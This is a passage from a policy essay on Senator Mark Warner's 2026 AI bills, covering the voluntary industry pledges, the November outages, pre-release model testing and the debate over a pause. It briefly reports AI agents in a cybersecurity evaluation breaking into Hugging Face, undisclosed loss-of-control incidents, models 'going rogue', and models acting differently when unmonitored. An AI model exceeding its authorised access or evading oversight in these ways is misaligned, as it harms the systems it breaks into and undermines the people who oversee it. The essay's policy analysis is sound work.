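On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced a second set of voluntary promises. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company would set up "robust internal controls," have an independent external auditor check them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

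This was more specific than the 2023 pledges about who would do the checking. But the auditors' reports would go to the company's own board, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding," had no legal force. He spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time," and Amodei told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion."

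Trump also announced that day that the government would call AI "super intelligence." Warner said the president's response to the companies' own warnings was to rename the technology and "tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves" (Gatz, 2026, *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'*).

He had responded much more favorably to the 2023 pledges, which were also unenforceable. Party loyalty may explain some of the difference, since Biden was a fellow Democrat. But Warner had asked for regulation both times, and in 2023 he could reasonably expect Congress to write a law soon and treat the pledges as a stopgap until then. Three years later Congress still had not written that law, so another set of pledges was harder to welcome.

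Five days earlier he had also offered a binding alternative, joining the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim in introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day and require companies to report serious safety and security incidents, whereas in 2023 he had requested a reporting channel. However, its requirements for testing before release apply to frontier models, much the same limit he had criticized in the July pledges. Gatz describes one likely reason, which is that the bill addresses models that can find and exploit software flaws without direct human prompting. By then such abilities had made the most capable models themselves a cybersecurity problem.

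### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft's email and office software, air traffic control, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The air traffic failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Many people suspected that an attack or AI had caused the failures.

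In a November 17 statement about recent outages, Warner said there was "no indication that these incidents are the result of a cyberattack," foreign interference or a coordinated effort, but called this assessment preliminary, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). He attributed the outages to AI finding flaws in many systems at once, which put "enormous pressure" on governments and companies to install fixes quickly and strained systems "that weren't built to handle that pace of change."

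Warner's view on attacks matched the official one. *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (The Washington Post, 2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" that the outages were connected and saw no sign of malign actors. The affected companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that officials considered the events unrelated, then repeated an unnamed technologist's belief that AI was responsible. Warner said two days after his statement that there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*). A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system, an anonymous source told the Associated Press the following week, but nobody has tied it to the outages.

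Press reports from that autumn support Warner's claim about pressure. The Washington Post reported that security specialists had nicknamed the previous month "Black October" because researchers, many using AI tools, had disclosed and then fixed so many serious vulnerabilities. On the day of Warner's statement, researchers announced that AI had helped them find a severe flaw in Java, a programming language that most Fortune 500 companies use. Oracle, which owns Java, released a security update, and American cyber authorities urged organizations to install it, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

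Administrators cannot safely delay installing a patch, because attackers can study what it changed, work out which flaw it closed, and attack anyone who has not installed it. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this, Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote. But installing a patch without enough testing can break the system it was meant to protect. In a letter that week, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds warned that testing and installing fixes can take "weeks or months" and may disrupt essential services (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

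It is much less certain that this pressure caused the November outages. The strongest evidence comes from the NSA's outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the agency patched flaws that AI had recently helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. The air traffic failure does not fit this explanation well. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed a flood of excess data in its network, and one of two suspected sources was a site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun rolling out over the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update.

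Warner nevertheless said that the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems." The public record supports that explanation for one outage but doesn't settle whether it applies to several others, though he may have known things from his committee work that he could not publish. He had better grounds for not permanently ruling anything out and for not blaming a rogue AI, even though many voters would have believed that explanation.

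Warner's April 2023 letters dealt with attacks on AI systems and attacks made with them, not this kind of harm. Here defenders were using AI as intended, and the damage came from how quickly everyone else had to react. Walsh (2026) reported in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* that Warner, by then the incoming chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. The law's effect would depend largely on whom the companies had to tell. Private reports to a government agency, like those he had proposed in 2023, could give administrators time to test a fix, while immediate publication would add to the rush that he blamed for the outages.

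## Jobs, human control and model testing: how Warner's concerns widened

In 2023, Warner did not rank job losses among the top dangers of AI. In a March 2026 interview for Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, he put unemployment among recent college graduates at about 9% and predicted that it would rise to 30%. He thought neither the government nor society was ready for the economic disruption of the next three to five years.

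He relied partly on what employers had told him. A law firm had stopped hiring first-year associates while it waited to see how the technology worked out. A midsized firm had cut its back-office team from 23 people to three, and some well-known firms had halved their internships or ended them. These accounts explain why a graduate might struggle to find a first job. But employers who talk to a senator about AI are not a representative sample, and they may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is slow.

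The national unemployment rate was 4.4% at the time, which Big Technology took as a sign that the mass job losses predicted after ChatGPT's release had not arrived. That rate is a poor test of Warner's forecast because it covers workers of every age, and recent graduates are a small share of them. If recent graduates made up 5% of the labor force, a jump in their unemployment from 9% to 30% would raise the national rate by about one percentage point. The 9% also depends on who counts as a recent graduate, since people a few months out of college are more likely to be looking for work than people five years out. A law graduate working in a café also counts as employed. Warner's forecast is extreme, but it is too early to say whether it is right.

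Warner called his two bills on the subject "small incremental steps." One, with Josh Hawley, would require companies and the federal government to report job losses caused by AI to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The reports would be most useful if they also covered positions that employers chose not to fill, because the law firm that stopped hiring had not dismissed anyone. The other, the Economy of the Future Commission Act with Mike Rounds, would set up a commission to suggest policies to soften the shock.

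He also wanted AI companies to help design and pay for a program to move students and recent graduates into different careers, Egitto (2026) reported that February in *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI*. It is unclear what the program would teach. Warner said that when he pressed industry leaders on what people should train for, "they don't really know either."

### From recording incidents to testing models

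His bills on AI systems themselves began with the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a record-keeping measure he introduced with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, on May 1, 2024. The federal government already kept catalogs of software flaws, but many tricks for fooling an AI model fit them badly because they do not look like conventional hacking. The bill would have updated the catalogs and created a public database of AI incidents, including near misses, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). Reporting would have been voluntary. IBM, whose chief executive had opposed licenses for AI systems at Schumer's first forum, supported the bill.

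The bill would also have established an AI Security Center at the NSA, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. Congress included such a center in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. This supports Warner's approach of taking small steps, though the provision was part of an annual act and placed no duties on AI companies.

Warner proposed such duties on July 21, 2026, when he introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act without a cosponsor. A company would have to give the NSA's center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Access would include the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the software needed to run it.

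The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than by its cost or the computing power used to train it. The definition covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security," economic security, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to test for this. The definition could cover a cheap model with a dangerous ability, which a spending threshold would miss. However, a developer may not know whether the law applies until someone has tested the model, and the board would need time to write the tests.

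The 21 days would also let operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and the companies that write their software, try the model against their own systems before criminals could. The NSA would then send the developer security guidance, but the developer could ignore it, and the testing section gives the agency no power to stop a release.

A company that withheld access would first get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it didn't, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* says the fines also cover failure to list a model in a new public registry, but the bill's text ties them only to the access rule. Withdrawing an open-source model would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

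Other parts of the bill anticipated the pressure to install software fixes, a pressure Warner would later blame for the November outages. Officials would have to plan for the growing number of software flaws that AI finds, including how to decide which to fix first. They would also have to consider whether AI changes the case for the government keeping a flaw secret, which lets spies exploit it but leaves everyone else exposed.

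### The September bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Warner introduced with Schatz and Kim on September 24, is stricter. As Gatz describes the bill, a permanent safety board in the Commerce Department would bring together independent technical experts and officials from five parts of the government, including the NSA and the Treasury. Developers of qualifying frontier models would have to give the board access to them, again including the weights, at least 45 days before public release. If "qualifying" means what it meant in July, models would qualify based on their capabilities.

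The board would set standards for evaluating models' dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, and for securing the places where people test these models. Developers would have to follow the standards that applied to them. This is the main change from July, when the advice was voluntary. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, which Warner's two earlier bills left voluntary.

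The bill has separate rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on other computer systems rather than only answering questions. The board's standards would let a system check which agent it was dealing with (authentication) and what that agent was allowed to do (authorization). A travel-booking agent, for example, may need a user's calendar and credit card but not their medical records. The requirements would vary with how independently the agent works. Developers would have to document an agent's intended uses and the limits of its authority. Such limits are useful whether an agent misbehaves because a criminal has hijacked it, it has misunderstood an instruction, or it has acquired a goal nobody intended.

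At September's maximum fine of $250,000 per violation per day, one continuing violation would cost a company about $91 million over a year. That would hurt a small developer but might not deter a company investing tens of billions of dollars. July's fine had a minimum and no stated maximum, so September's is not necessarily tougher.

A more serious weakness is that the 45 days run from public release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and an accident in those months would come before the board's deadline. ARI (2026), a letter to senators organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation and signed by groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Warner's incident reports and standards for test environments could cover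 part of this gap. Bengio's 2023 proposal went much further, with checks before full training.

### What prompted the stricter bill

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two House members responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That article, dated July 23, reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only days earlier. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* dates Warner's July bill to the 21st. The break-in probably did not prompt the bill, because a text of more than 40 pages takes longer than a few days to draft.

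The break-in is a more plausible influence on the September bill, which would regulate both autonomous hacking and the security of test environments. But Warner himself pointed to later events. On September 24 he told Virginia reporters that "over the last two weeks" it had come to feel as if "this issue has arrived" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

During those weeks, people inside the AI industry were issuing warnings. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) introduced a September 15 interview with him by citing researchers who had resigned over safety and prominent figures in the field who wanted stronger government oversight. Jacob Coxon, one of those who resigned, left Anthropic warning of human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). On September 29, Warner said that the firms building the most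 powerful systems were themselves telling Congress that the technology was advancing faster than its safeguards.

Warner presented this as the public catching up with him, and said he already had "a basket full of legislation." This is partly true, since his July bill came before the September resignations. But his demands had also grown in two months, from 21 days' access and optional advice to 45 days' access and binding standards.

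### Cruz's objection and the race with China

Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. He did not expect it to work, telling the Virginia reporters, "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing." Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected on September 29, according to Warner's office. Two days later Warner promised to continue, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). A request that is likely to fail can still make an opponent object in public, though a single objection doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill.

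Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, where Warner's July bill was waiting, and was negotiating a rival bipartisan AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar. On the morning of his objection, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that those talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was "frustrated by that." Warner's request would have bypassed both the committee and the talks, which is a likely motive for Cruz's objection. This is an inference from the timing, not Cruz's own explanation.

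Cruz did not necessarily oppose all strong rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care. It would also let the government block unsafe models, a power that Warner's July bill had not given the NSA. But the draft would override state AI laws. In its letter, ARI urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Disagreement over state laws could therefore block a bill even if senators agreed on testing.

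Other Republicans opposed regulation more broadly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that companies "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump had called the issue a "hoax." Tillis rejected that word but said regulation should start with the industry, and Congress could then turn some of the results into law. Tillis had cosponsored Warner's voluntary bill in 2024, but the September bill's sponsors were all Democrats. Warner seems to have lost Republican support by seeking tougher requirements.

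On China, Warner replied that the United States could lose the race because it lacked rules. He told Egitto in February that if the government mishandled AI, the public might turn against it so strongly that the country would "walk away from it" while China continued. He warned that populists on the left and right would shut down innovation if its benefits were not widely shared. On this view, guardrails protect the American lead by keeping AI politically acceptable.

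The argument is reasonable but hard to prove, because it justifies a small, certain delay by the risk of a backlash that may never come. The delay may be shorter than 45 days, since a company could hand over a nearly finished model while continuing its own testing, but it could be much longer if the board kept demanding changes. Warner also assumes that people will trust a technology more if a government board has tested it, which would require the board to do the job well.

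Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the chances of a vote. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland senator challenging Schumer for majority leader, promised to advance bipartisan bills that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass.

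### Human control and extinction

Responding to Trump on September 29, Warner said that American leadership in AI also meant making sure the systems "remain under human control." That phrase is much closer to Bengio's concern than anything in Warner's 2023 letters, but it is general and could refer to a superintelligence that resists shutdown or to an office AI agent with too much access to accounts.

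The July bill does not make clear which he meant. Its definitions and testing rules do not mention extinction or loss of control. They do mention alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, but as something an outside attacker might try to defeat, in a list that also includes data poisoning and model theft, both subjects of his April 2023 letters. The bill defines an AI safety incident as any event that materially raises the risk of a system endangering life, health, property or the environment. Losing control of a model would surely qualify, but so would many less dramatic failures.

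Other proposals addressed catastrophic risk more explicitly. Roll Call reported that a bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. ARI told senators in its letter that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks." Warner's bills cover many of the same models but focus mainly on cybersecurity and national security.

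This affects what the tests would need to measure. A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do when asked, while a test for loss of control must also measure what it does unprompted, or when it appears to have inferred that it is not being monitored. The NSA is well suited to testing hacking ability. The September board could do both kinds of testing because it would include outside experts and write its own standards, but it might concentrate on hacking unless Congress told it to do more.

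Warner's strongest language in 2026 was about whether Congress could act as fast as AI was progressing. "I am terrified," he told Big Technology when asked about this in an interview mostly about jobs. The remark was not an estimate of extinction risk.

Warner's position had nonetheless changed substantially since 2023. That year he objected that the White House pledges concentrated on the most capable models, and his main requests to companies were voluntary. In 2026 he proposed compulsory access to those models before anyone could buy them. The reasons he gave had changed less. A senator who considered extinction very unlikely could support the September bill on cybersecurity grounds alone.

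### Sanders's call for a pause

On March 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause construction of new data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office described the purpose as ensuring "the safety of humanity." According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, limited environmental damage, kept utility bills down, prevented job displacement and shared AI companies' wealth with the public.

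Warner called the proposed data center moratorium "idiocy" the same day, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). A moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker," he said, as quoted in NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. The Latin Times reported that he also said it was ridiculous to think anyone could put this genie back in the bottle. He agreed with Johnson about a moratorium, but they differed over whether the government should regulate companies that kept building.

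Sanders's bill partly addressed the concern about China by also banning exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, including China. It therefore aimed to slow both the United States and China, but its success would depend on how quickly China could make the chips or obtain them elsewhere. Halting construction is also an imprecise way to control AI, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, while a hospital that wanted more computing power for an ordinary program might have to wait.

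In August Sanders went further and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development itself. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he wrote in a letter quoted in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. He cited recent incidents of models going rogue and the use of AI to create new viruses, and reminded the companies that they had promised to stop if their systems became too risky to control safely. Warner's March remarks were about data centers, but his point about China would also apply to a pause that only American companies observed.

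If nobody yet knows how to control a more capable system, testing it for 45 days may only confirm the problem, while Sanders's pause would at least give researchers more time. But a pause that lasts until AI is safe requires a way to tell when it is safe, and the tests in Warner's bill are an early attempt at one.
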